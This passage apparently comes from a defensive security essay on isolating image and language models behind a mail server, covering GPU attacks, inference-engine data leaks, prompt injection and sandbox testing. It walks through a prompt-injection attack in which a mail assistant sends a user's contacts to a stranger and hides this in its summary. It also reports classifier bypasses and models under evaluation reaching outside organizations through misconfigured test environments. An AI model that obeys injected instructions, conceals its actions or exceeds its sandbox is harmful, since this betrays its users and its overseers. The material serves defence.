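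| GPUThor | 2026 | RTX A6000 | Escalated privileges and crashed the card | None |

Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA GPUs became more powerful within about a year. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight bit flips on an A6000 and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes 1,171 bit flips for the GeForge attack on an RTX 3060.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in the attacker's own GPU page table, which gave an ordinary GPU program access to all of the card's memory. They read cryptographic keys and model weights belonging to other processes, and cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% by changing a single instruction in a mathematics library. They then altered data that NVIDIA's kernel driver accepted from the card without proper checks, and used the resulting memory errors to become root.

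NVIDIA's main advice had been to turn on ECC, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is not enough. With ECC off, the attack flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte across four card models, at least 95 times the best earlier result. At that rate, some 16-byte groups contain two or three flips. ECC can miscorrect a group with three flips without reporting an error. It reports an error for a group with two, but the card keeps running for about 10 ms, long enough for an attacker to use the corrupted data.

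Researchers caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000 with ECC on, and each error made the card unusable until it was reset. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA planned to publish a security notice on 25 August.

These attacks require the attacker to run their own programs on the card. A sender who only steers the image model's output cannot do this, but an attacker with code execution in the inference process can, and the restrictions on files, network and user ID would not stop them. So far the attacks have been tested only in laboratories, and they have succeeded only on one generation of NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory. The A100, which has a different type of memory, showed no bit flips in a 2025 test, but that test used a much weaker method than GPUThor.

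The operator should still turn on ECC, since it stops the earlier attacks. ECC can slow the GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, and at least two cloud providers leave it off by default on rented GPUs. Denying the decoder access to the GPU helps more, because a malicious image is most likely to give an attacker code execution in the decoder. If the image model is small enough to run on the CPU, the operator can avoid using the GPU altogether.

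### One worker for many users

A GPU works most efficiently on many inputs at once, so an inference engine uses a process, often called a worker, to collect requests that arrive at about the same time and compute them together as a batch. Isolating the worker in its own process protects the mail server from it, but all the users' data is still together in that process and usually in one GPU context. Neither the CPU's nor the GPU's page tables separate one user's data from another's. Only the engine's own bookkeeping does, and a mistake there can expose data even if no component is compromised.

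vLLM had such a mistake. NIST's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), published on 13 August, describes an integer overflow in code that runs on the card. To find where a piece of input begins, the code multiplied a block number by 2 and by *d*, the width of a layer. If a product is too large for the variable that holds it, it wraps around to a small number, and the code reads from the wrong place. One user could then receive part or all of the answer to another user's request in the same batch.

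If *d* is 14,336, as in some models with 8 billion parameters, a 32-bit product wraps around when the block number reaches 149,797, so triggering the error would require an unusually large batch. This may be why MITRE lists the attack complexity as high and the severity as only 5.3 out of 10. CISA recorded a proof of concept on the day of publication. Version 0.27.0 fixed the flaw.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) describes a related vLLM flaw from July. The engine reserved GPU memory for a full-sized result without clearing that memory, then filled only part of it. The rest could contain data from other users' requests. LeftoverLocals had leaked data between processes in a similar way, but here one process handled both users' requests, so no driver setting would have helped.

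If the mail server's image model had a bug like the first one, the server might receive a harmless holiday photo's score instead of the score for the attacker's fake bank notice. The server's check would accept that score because it is a valid number from 0 to 1.

When clients share a worker, one of them can also stop the service for all. NIST's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail* covers a flaw in vLLM's speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them. A certain sequence of valid requests could make the engine choose a token number just beyond the end of the vocabulary. The engine converted it to −1 and used it in the next step, which triggered a GPU error and crashed the worker. Any remote client that could send generation requests could cause this, and everyone's requests then failed until someone restarted the worker. The flaw became public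 on 6 July 2026, and version 0.24.0 fixed it.

Access controls in front of the engine don't solve these problems. In *Inference Engines Are a Security Boundary*, a blog post from a company that sells such controls, Lin (2026) concedes that separate keys and labels for each customer make requests easier to trace but cannot prevent a mix-up inside a shared batch.

### Timing leaks through shared caches

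Even when an engine works correctly, its users can learn about each other from its response times. Engines for language models often store the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, so that a later prompt with the same beginning starts faster. If users share this cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt began, send the guess and time the reply. If the reply is fast, the guess was probably right. The vLLM project disclosed such a leak in 2025 as CVE-2025-46570. vLLM 0.9.0 added a salt, a value sent with each request, so that only requests with the same salt share cached results. This protects users from each other only if the operator gives each user a different salt.

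The image model has no prompts, but the operator might add a similar cache that stores the verdict for each image the mail server has seen. If the server checks attachments before confirming that it has accepted a message, a sender could attach a leaked photograph and time the confirmation. If it arrived 50 ms early, someone on the server had probably received the same photograph before. A separate cache for each user would prevent this, but the model would have to classify a widely sent image once per recipient.

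Chromium's guidelines for large models warn that when Chrome reuses a model for several purposes, side channels will probably reveal something about earlier inputs. They ask developers to separate the sessions but don't specify how. Running the sessions in separate processes removes the engine's shared cache, but the processor's own caches, which Spectre attacks also use, may still leak weaker signals.

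### One worker per user, per trust level or for all

Giving each user a separate worker is the most reliable way to keep users apart, and the main obstacle is GPU memory. For example, an operator might serve 20 users with a model that has 8 GB of weights, where each GPU context takes 400 MB. The operator might sort these users into three trust levels, such as administrators, employees and outside customers.

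| Arrangement | Workers | GPU memory | 80 GB cards needed | Whose data an attacker in one worker can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all | 1 | 8.4 GB | 1 | All 20 users' |
| One per trust level | 3 | 25.2 GB | 1 | That of users at the same level |
| One per user | 20 | 168 GB | 3 | One user's |

These figures leave out the memory for requests in progress, which can be several gigabytes for a language model. Separate workers also lose much of the benefit of batching, because each one processes only its own users' requests.

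If the operator wants a worker per user, MIG may not require more hardware. An 80 GB A100 divides into seven partitions of 10 GB, each large enough for one worker, so 20 workers need three cards. Without MIG, nine workers would fit on a card with almost no memory to spare, so 20 would still need three cards.

Often only a few users are active at once. The operator could then keep four worker slots, which take 33.6 GB, and start a new worker whenever a slot passes to a different user. Copying 8 GB of weights to the card takes 0.8 seconds at 10 GB per second, and the engine also needs time to start. This delay would be acceptable at the start of a long conversation but too long for single attachments.

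Trust levels work well when the people at each level could see each other's data anyway, for example because they belong to the same company. They work badly when a level is a catch-all for everyone else, because twenty competing customers on the "outside" level would be as exposed to each other as if everyone shared a single worker.

A company's own mail server can reasonably use one inference process for all incoming attachments, as long as each message has its own decoder process. A hosting company should give each customer its own worker and, if it can afford the hardware, its own MIG partition or GPU.

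## Limiting what a steered output can cause

Giving each customer a separate worker keeps their data apart, but it doesn't make the model's answers more reliable. To get a fake bank notice past the mail server, an attacker can adjust the picture until the model scores it as harmless, without attacking the decoder. The decoder process then returns pixels of the right size, the inference process returns a valid score, say 0.03, and both replies pass the server's format checks. The wrong score reaches the server through the normal reply channel, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a memory flaw or cross a process boundary.

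### Untrustworthy input gives untrustworthy output

Chromium's rule is that anyone who controls any input to a model controls all its output. This matters most when a model reads several inputs together. If a model that summarizes mail receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's message, the developer has to treat the whole summary as if the stranger had written it. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, a guide from a security consultancy, similarly concludes that a model should be trusted only as much as the author of the least trusted data it reads.

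A model therefore cannot sanitize data, meaning turn untrusted data into something a program can safely act on. If one model rewrites suspicious messages before a second model reads them, an attacker can write a message that makes the first model put instructions for the second into its rewrite. A model that screens messages for attacks has the same weakness, because it also reads the attacker's text. Screening can reduce the number of successful attacks, but a message that passes is still untrusted.

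The rule describes a worst case, and in practice most attempts to steer a model fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which attackers succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give even odds of at least one success, and sending 140 messages costs almost nothing. Developers therefore have good reason to plan for attackers gaining complete control, even though they rarely do.

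### One wrong score for one attachment

On the mail server, a wrong score lets one harmful attachment through. The recipient sees the fake bank notice and may believe it, just as they might if the server had no image model. The attacker doesn't get the TLS key or anyone's mail, because the server uses the score only to decide whether to deliver that attachment.

However, a picture that fools the model once will probably fool it for every recipient until the operator changes the model. An attacker with an account on the server can also send test pictures to themselves and see which ones arrive. Limiting how many pictures a sender can submit slows this testing, and if users can report a harmful picture, the operator can block further copies of it.

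The damage stays this small only if nothing else depends on the score. If the server skipped its virus scanner for images with a low score, or trusted a sender after ten harmless pictures, a steered score would do much more than deliver one image. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler recommends finding such problems by replacing every model in the design with an attacker and working out what that attacker could do.

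### A mail assistant that can act

The operator might later add a language model that summarizes each user's new mail. The operator also lets it read the user's address book and send mail so that it can handle routine correspondence. The model runs in a tightly sandboxed process with no network access. It acts by including a request in its output, usually the name of a function and its arguments. The mail server carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

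A stranger can now attack the user through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably tell who wrote which instructions.

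A successful attack might go like this:

1. The server gives the model a stranger's message to summarize. The message contains instructions to collect the user's contacts.
2. The model requests the address book. The server reads it from the database, using its own login, and returns it.
3. The model requests an email to the stranger with the contacts in it, and the server sends it.
4. The model returns an ordinary summary, so the user notices nothing.

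The sandbox worked throughout, and the model's process never opened a file or a network connection, because the mail server did both on its behalf. The mail server is a confused deputy, since it treats the request as the user's and uses its own authority to act for the stranger. The model can therefore cause any action that the server will perform at its request, however few system calls the model's own process can make.

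The fourth step is realistic. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the final reply also met conditions such as hiding what the model had done. In one scenario, a marketing email told a mail assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Even an action that seems harmless can leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant that could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could include images from outside websites, and an image's web address can contain data. When the user opened the message, their mail program requested the image, which could send the attacker links to the user's files. A developer therefore has to consider which programs will display or process the output, as well as who receives it.

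### Reducing the authority behind the output

The first remedy is to narrow the output type. If the assistant only has to sort mail, it can be limited to returning one of five folder numbers, and the worst a stranger can do is get a message put in the wrong folder. Brauchler recommends numbers, choices from a fixed list and other objects that contain no free text, because no filter can reliably separate safe sentences from dangerous ones. A summary has to be text, but the server can display it as plain text, without images or clickable links, and never treat it as a request.

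The second remedy is to keep credentials in the host program. A model can repeat anything in its input, so a password in its instructions may end up in a reply to a stranger. The model should only name the action, and the host program should supply the login. NCC Group extends this to other arguments that the model doesn't need to choose. For example, the host program already knows whose mailbox is open, so it should fill in the user's ID. Otherwise a steered model could supply another user's ID.

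This keeps the password secret, but the server will still use it for whatever the model requests. The third remedy is therefore to have the host program check each action against the user's rights. Developers who write a separate check for every function may forget one. NCC Group instead recommends that the server attach the user's session token to the model's requests and send them through the same interface as the user's own. A request without a valid session then fails, and a steered assistant can open only the mailboxes its user can open.

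The address book attack would still pass this check, because users may read their own contacts and send mail to anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorized. The server also has to check whose text the model has read. A stranger may not read the user's address book, so a model that has just read a stranger's message should not be able to either. The server would allow such a model to take only actions that both the user and the stranger are permitted to take.

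The server can also ask the user to confirm an action. It should control the confirmation button and display the actual recipient and text, since a steered model could describe the action misleadingly. But people become careless about confirming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers of its coding assistant. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Still, the result suggests reserving confirmation for rare and important actions.

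The fourth remedy is to separate the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act. On the mail server, this could work as follows:

1. A reader model receives the stranger's message. It cannot request any actions.
2. It returns a summary, which the server shows to the user, and a few typed values, such as a proposed meeting time.
3. The server checks the typed values and passes them to a second model, along with the user's own request. This model can request actions, but it never receives the message or the summary.

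A stranger who steers the reader can propose a false meeting time but cannot give the second model instructions. This protection disappears if the server adds the summary to the second model's conversation history, because the summary may contain the stranger's instructions. The two models can use the same weights, as long as the server never mixes their inputs. Two research designs, CaMeL and FIDES, are also meant to stop prompt injection through the structure of the system.

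### The lethal trifecta and Meta's rule for agents

Two rules help developers notice when they have given a model too much authority. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal the data from a system with all three, and Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and Chromium's Rule of 2, and applies to AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools.

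| | Chromium's Rule of 2 | Willison's lethal trifecta | Meta's rule for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Untrustworthy inputs | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | High privilege | Private data | Sensitive systems or private data |
| Third property | Unsafe implementation language | External communication | Changing state or communicating externally |
| Main danger | Code execution through a memory error | Theft of data | Theft of data and harmful actions |

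In *Chromium Docs*, Willison credits the software engineer Alex Russell with pointing out the similarity to Chromium's rule. But the rules address different attacks, and a program can satisfy one while breaking another. Rewriting the mail assistant in Rust would satisfy the Rule of 2 but do nothing against prompt injection. Conversely, an image model that returns a single score cannot send data out while its code runs as written, but its C decoder still makes it dangerous to run inside the mail server's process.

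Meta's rule covers more than the trifecta because it includes changes of state. An assistant that can delete mail but not send it falls outside the trifecta, yet a stranger could still use it to destroy messages.

Meta uses a mail assistant as an example and gives three ways to secure it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user approves the draft. The first offers incomplete protection, since a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text. The second rules out most of what people want from a mail assistant, so the third is the most practical.

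The limit of two properties applies within a session, but an agent can sometimes change which two it has. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens private files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give false information. The mail assistant could, without sending anything, tell its user that a fake bank notice is genuine.

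### How often prompt injection still succeeds

The competition is the largest of the recent tests. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. But one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to devise a new attack each time.

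Those models date from 2025, and some newer ones resist much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% with up to 15. With up to 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to Anthropic's own documentation.

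Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action before the coding assistant takes it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access. The attackers had prepared their attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models under test, so the zero success rate is weak evidence of how the Claude models would hold up against attacks adapted to them.

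*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run harmful code despite auto mode's classifier. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the successes show that the classifier is not an isolation boundary.

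The strongest evidence about determined attackers comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Its tests had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and the results of earlier tries. In each of 100 scenarios, a model was doing one task and the agents had up to 320 tries to make it call an unrelated tool with the right arguments. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attack failed, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

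| Model under attack | After 150 tries | After 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's strength made a large difference. When weaker Gemini models led the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. A model that looks safe today may therefore become easier to attack as attacking models improve, even if nobody changes it.

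These figures probably overstate the danger to a deployed product. The researchers switched off Gemini's defences outside the model, and the unrelated actions were mostly harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests was less likely to refuse them. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the attack still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. An attacker who emails the mail server would not normally see the result of each try. But if the operator uses a publicly available model, the attacker can practise on their own copy and send only the message that worked.

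Even the lowest of these rates is too high for the mail server's operator to rely on the model's resistance alone. If strangers sent 1,000 malicious messages a day and 0.2% succeeded, two would get through daily. A more resistant model is still worth choosing, but the operator should limit what the assistant can do on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

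Each remedy removes something that a user might want. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, restricts the network requests that an attacker could use to send out private data. Willison welcomes it because its restrictions don't depend on another model's judgement. But OpenAI's chief information security officer said it involves "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and is not meant for everyone. Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop an injected instruction from making an answer wrong.

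Waiting for a user to confirm actions takes time. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which gives a rough idea of how much constant approval slows people down. But Anthropic sells the product, and users who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. Confirmation may also defeat the purpose of an assistant that works while its user is asleep, a problem that Meta acknowledges.

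On the mail server, the operator can choose among several versions of the assistant:

| What the assistant may do | What a successful injection can cause | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sort mail into fixed folders | A message in the wrong folder | Summaries and replies |
| Summarize one message at a time as plain text | A false or incomplete summary | Links, images and replies |
| Draft a reply from that message alone, for the user to send | A misleading draft that a careless user sends | Automatic replies and answers that draw on other mail |
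| Read the address book and send mail freely | Theft of contacts and fraud in the user's name | Nothing |

The third version is a sensible default. It saves most of the typing, and because the model sees only the message it is answering, it has no other private data to leak. The server should also fix the recipient as the original sender and treat everything the model writes as the body of the draft. The split between a reader model and an acting model allows answers that draw on the user's calendar or older mail, but the operator then has to define and check every value that passes between the two.

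## Testing the boundary as if the component were already compromised

The mail server's operator has sandboxed the image component, written checks for its replies and limited what a verdict can cause. Any of these measures could still be missing from the running system. The kernel may lack a feature, the launcher may pass on a variable it shouldn't, or an error handler may deliver an attachment that the server should hold back. The operator can find such gaps without a real decoder flaw. They can replace the component with a harmless program that tries what an attacker would try, and record what works.

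### The probe program

The probe tries to access each item in the inventory of what the component could reach as a library call. It makes only ordinary requests that the sandbox should refuse, and uses no exploits.

1. Set up a test machine with the same kernel, drivers and settings as the real server. Plant decoys on it: a made-up database password in the server's configuration, a made-up token in its environment, a file that only the server's user ID may read, and a small test service on the internal network.
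2. Build the probe from the component's own start-up code and replace only the function that decodes or classifies an image. The probe then starts at the point where an attacker would take over, with the same libraries and drivers loaded.
3. Call the probe as a library function inside the test mail server. Every attempt should succeed.
4. Start the probe through the normal launcher, with a new process for each attempt. Record whether the attempt succeeded, which error the kernel returned, or which signal ended the process.
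5. Repeat step 4 with the seccomp filter off.
6. Repeat it from one of the threads that the inference library starts, in case Landlock doesn't cover them.

The third step is a control. If the probe misspells the path of the decoy file, it will fail to open the file both inside and outside the sandbox. Without the control, the operator would mistakenly credit the sandbox for the failure.

Each attempt needs its own process because a seccomp filter may kill the probe at its first forbidden call. The filter can also hide that another layer is missing. If it blocks all calls that open files, the probe can't open the decoy file whether or not Landlock is active. Repeating the attempt with the filter off tests whether Landlock and the file permissions stop it by themselves.

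The probe should be compiled code that makes system calls directly, since an attacker who exploits the decoder doesn't go through a Python interpreter. For the cloud metadata service, the probe only needs to check whether a connection opens. If it requested credentials, real ones could end up in the test log.

### The expected results

This is the result sheet for the mail server, which runs one decoder process per message and one long-running inference process that uses the graphics card.

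| What the probe tries | Decoder | Inference process | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the decoy password in its own memory | Fails | Fails | The launcher copied the server's memory and never replaced it |
| Find the decoy token in its environment | Fails | Fails | The launcher passes on the server's variables |
| Use descriptors other than its pipes | Finds none | Finds only the weights and the graphics card | The component inherited a file or connection, perhaps the one to the database |
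| Open the server's decoy file | Fails | Fails | The component has the server's user ID, or the file's permissions are too loose |
| Open a file that every user may read | Fails | Fails | Landlock is missing, or its rules are too broad |
| Check whether it may signal the server | Fails | Fails | The two share a user ID, so an attacker could stop the server |
| Connect to the internal test service | Fails | Fails | The component still has a network |
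| Connect to the metadata service | Fails | Fails | An attacker could obtain credentials for the cloud account |
| Start another program | Fails | Fails | The seccomp filter is missing or too broad |
| Allocate slightly more memory than its cap | Fails | Fails | An attacker could exhaust the machine's memory |
| Open the graphics card | Fails | Works | The decoder can reach the graphics driver for no reason, or the inference process can't do its job |
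| Read a request and return a reply | Works | Works | The restrictions are too tight |

On Linux, a program can send signal number 0 to find out whether it may signal another process. The kernel checks the permission but delivers no signal.

Some faults appear only on certain machines or after a later change. A sandbox that skips unavailable layers, as mistral.rs does in its `auto` mode, may pass every test on the developer's laptop but let the probe read files on an older server. The component can also inherit a secret months after the first test if someone adds a token to the server's environment and the launcher isn't set to remove it.

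A reachable metadata service is the most urgent problem to fix, because the credentials it provides may allow much more than the mail server's own user ID does. Missing network restrictions are also a risk for components other than image decoders. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that models under evaluation reached outside organizations from misconfigured test environments.

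The sheet covers only the routes the operator thought to list. Even if a probe fails every attempt, the kernel it runs on may have an unknown flaw.

### Bad replies and sudden exits

An attacker inside the component can also attack the mail server through the component's replies. Ade advises Chromium developers to assume that all other processes are already compromised and to validate every message from them. To test whether the mail server validates the component's replies, the operator replaces the component with a stand-in that misbehaves on purpose.

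Some of the tests have no equivalent for a library call. In their survey of compartmentalized software, Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that timeouts and the failure of the called component are new kinds of error that the calling program must handle.

| What the stand-in does | What the mail server should do |
|---|---|
| Returns NaN, infinity, −0.1 or 1.5 as the score | Reject the score and hold back the attachment |
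| Sends more than 150,528 bytes of pixels | Stop reading, kill the decoder and hold back the attachment |
| Sends the score at one byte per second | Give up after two seconds in total |
| Sends a valid score after the deadline | Discard it, and never apply it to the next attachment |
| Stops reading while the server sends pixels | Give up after two seconds, and handle other mail in the meantime |
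| Exits halfway through its reply | Hold back the attachment and keep running |
| Crashes on every image, including the known harmless one | Stop restarting it at the cap, and answer new messages that contain images with a temporary error |

In each test, the operator should check what happened to the attachment as well as whether the server survived. Suppose a developer sets the verdict to "harmless" before calling the component, and the error handler logs the error and continues. When an attachment crashes the component, the server survives but delivers the attachment. Ordinary tests won't reveal this because the component normally returns a verdict.

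Frameworks can add behaviour that the developer didn't write. Google's Sandboxed API, for example, automatically repeats failed calls and restarts faulty components, according to Lefeuvre and colleagues. A mail server built on it could retry the same malicious attachment, so the operator should count how many times that attachment reaches the decoder.

An invalid write in the mail server may corrupt memory without crashing the server, so the operator should run these tests on a version compiled with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program and reports invalid memory accesses.

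### The ConfFuzz study

Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) report the largest test of this kind in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023. They studied what happens when developers split an existing program and leave the interface between the parts unchanged. Their tool, ConfFuzz, works on the program before it is split.

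1. The researchers choose a likely boundary, such as the calls between an image program and its PNG library, and treat one side as malicious.
2. The program does a normal job, such as converting an image. ConfFuzz intercepts the calls and changes what the malicious side sends: return values, arguments, and any data that both sides can reach.
3. AddressSanitizer reports memory errors. ConfFuzz groups crashes with the same cause and discards those in which the malicious side damaged only itself.
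4. ConfFuzz replays each crash it can reproduce with fewer and fewer changes, to find the smallest set that still causes it.

The tests covered 25 applications and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations, and produced 15,371 crashes that revealed 629 distinct bugs. In 379 of these bugs, an untrusted library could harm the code that called it. In the other 250, an untrusted program could harm a library meant to protect something, such as a cryptographic key.

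Only three combinations had no bugs, and in all three the data flowed one way, from the program into the library. The number of functions in an interface did not predict the number of bugs. ConfFuzz found 71 bugs at Apache's module interface, where the test covered a single function that passes a structure with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers. For the same conversion job, the image program ImageMagick had 44 bugs at its interface with the PNG library and 14 at its interface with the TIFF library. The complexity of the data matters more, which favours simple data such as the mail server's four-byte score and fixed block of pixels.

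Two of the findings suggest further tests for the mail server. About 42% of the crashes needed more than one change, and many of these bugs were in error-handling code that the program reached only after the library reported a failure. The stand-in should therefore combine faults, for example by sending half the pixels, then an invalid byte count, then exiting. In about a third of the combinations with an untrusted library, bad data also crashed a part of the program that had no direct contact with the library, because another part had forwarded the data. The mail server forwards the decoder's pixels to the inference process, so the operator should also send that process all-black, all-white and random pixels and confirm that it returns a valid score.

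ConfFuzz also tested whether isolating OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, would protect the TLS key. The researchers simulated the isolation with the boundary in two different places, and in both, a single bug was enough to extract the key. They concluded that OpenSSL's interface would need a redesign before isolation could reliably protect keys.

Most of the interfaces behind the figure of 629 were never meant to protect one part of a program from another, and a developer who split the program carefully would add checks, so the figure is not a failure rate for real sandboxes. However, the researchers found one bug in a boundary that people rely on, between the web server Nginx's privileged master process and its workers. When a worker crashes, the master cleans up locks in memory that the two share, and a malicious worker could use this to corrupt the master's memory. The effect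 was small because the worker had little control over what the master overwrote.

However, ConfFuzz doesn't look for leaked data or double fetches, and in one combination the test job used only 3 of 72 functions, so a clean run is weak evidence that an interface is safe. But ConfFuzz did find every bug that an earlier project had addressed when it repaired the interface between Apache and a text-formatting library by hand, and one more.

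### When to repeat the tests

The operator should run the probe and the reply tests on every kernel version they support and again after every update, including updates to libraries that seem unrelated to the sandbox. The release notes for version 9.2 of OpenSSH (2023), a project with two decades of experience in privilege separation, list three examples of what can go wrong:

- Developers had accidentally left a debugging option for the seccomp filter switched on during the 9.1 release cycle.
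- Recent versions of the standard C library had begun to use a system call that the filter did not permit, in some configurations when an error occurred.
- A list of permitted connections failed open if it contained only one entry, because the program ignored the first entry.

A test that used only valid input would have missed the second, so the mail server test needs to send the real component damaged images as well as good ones. The third affected a setting in the client rather than the sandbox, but a test that permits one destination and tries a different one would have caught it.

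Twelve attempts in two processes, with and without the filter, come to 48 short runs per kernel, so a script can do them all in a few minutes at most. The operator can also run a shorter version of the test whenever the mail server starts, and block the startup if the results have changed.

### The record of deployed privilege separation

The survey by Lefeuvre and colleagues lists OpenSSH, OpenBSD's slaacd, Nginx workers and browser site isolation as cases where separation limited the damage from flaws. The underlying reports on OpenSSH and slaacd are more cautious.

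The OpenSSH flaw, CVE-2023-25136, was a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. OpenSSH's developers introduced it in version 9.1 and fixed it in 9.2, on 2 February 2023. An attacker could trigger it before logging in, but it was in OpenSSH's unprivileged process, which is also sandboxed on most major platforms. The developers did not believe anyone could exploit it.

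Qualys' *double-free vulnerability in OpenSSH server 9.1 (CVE-2023-25136)* (2023), a mailing-list post of 13 February, reports that on OpenBSD 7.2 the security company's researchers could make the server's sandboxed process jump to any address they chose. They still had to run their own code and then escape the sandbox, which would take a second bug, in the privileged parent process or the kernel. They didn't know whether either step was feasible. On Linux, Qualys had achieved nothing useful by 9 March. As far as these posts show, the attack stopped before it tested the sandbox. The case shows that a flaw can turn out more exploitable than its developers expect, and that separating the sandboxed process from its privileged parent left the attacker with an extra obstacle.

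slaacd configures a machine's IPv6 addresses. As Quarkslab's *Heap overflow in OpenBSD's slaacd via Router Advertisement* explains, it sends requests to routers and parses their answers, so it reads data that someone else on the network may have forged. In February and March 2022, OpenBSD fixed two flaws that let such an answer overflow a buffer. MITRE's *CVE-2022-27881* and MITRE's *CVE-2022-27882* both note that privilege separation and pledge, an OpenBSD feature that limits a process to the kinds of system call it has declared, "can prevent exploitation". This is a judgement about the design and not a report of an attack that failed.

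The survey also lists flaws in the interfaces themselves. For OpenSSH, these include a way around authentication in 2006 and sandbox escapes fixed in versions 7.0 and 7.4. Researchers have also reported interface flaws in Firefox and Nginx and a way to bypass site isolation in Chrome. An attacker who already controlled the restricted process could have used flaws like these to get past the boundary, though Lefeuvre and colleagues don't say whether anyone did. They expect interface flaws to become the main kind of vulnerability if more developers split their programs.

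These cases don't show how often separation succeeds. When a sandbox stops an attack, the only trace may be a crashed process and a line in a log, and few operators investigate or publish what they find, but a sandbox escape usually gets an advisory. The published cases also come from projects with unusually skilled security developers, and neither OpenSSH nor slaacd uses a graphics card. A particular mail server's own result sheet is better evidence about its isolation than the history of OpenSSH.

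### Reassessing an advisory

Whoever rates a flaw for an advisory usually doesn't know where an operator runs the affected code. Ade thinks a bug that lets malicious code run is much less severe in one of Chrome's sandboxed processes than in its main process, and n8n's advisories make a similar distinction between n8n's two modes.

CVSS, the common ten-point severity scale, lets an operator adjust a published score for their own installation. Suppose an advisory describes a flaw in an image decoder that anyone can exploit over the network without an account. The table uses the CVSS 3.1 formula to score the flaw for three places where the mail server might run that decoder.

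| Where the decoder runs | What the attacker gains | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the mail server | Everyone's mail, the keys and control of the service | High, high, high | 9.8 |
| In the sandboxed inference process | Other users' pictures as they arrive, and false verdicts | Low, low, low | 7.3 |
| In its own process for each message | False pixels for the attacker's own attachment | None, low, low | 6.5 |

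The low ratings are judgements, and an operator whose users send medical images might rate the confidentiality loss in the second row as high.

To reassess an advisory, the operator should find every process that contains the affected code, including copies bundled inside other libraries. If a second copy of the decoder made thumbnails inside the mail server, the score would return to 9.8. The operator should then check who supplies the data that reaches the flaw, and use the latest result sheet for each process to see what an attacker could still reach. They shouldn't lower the score based on a sheet from before the last kernel update.

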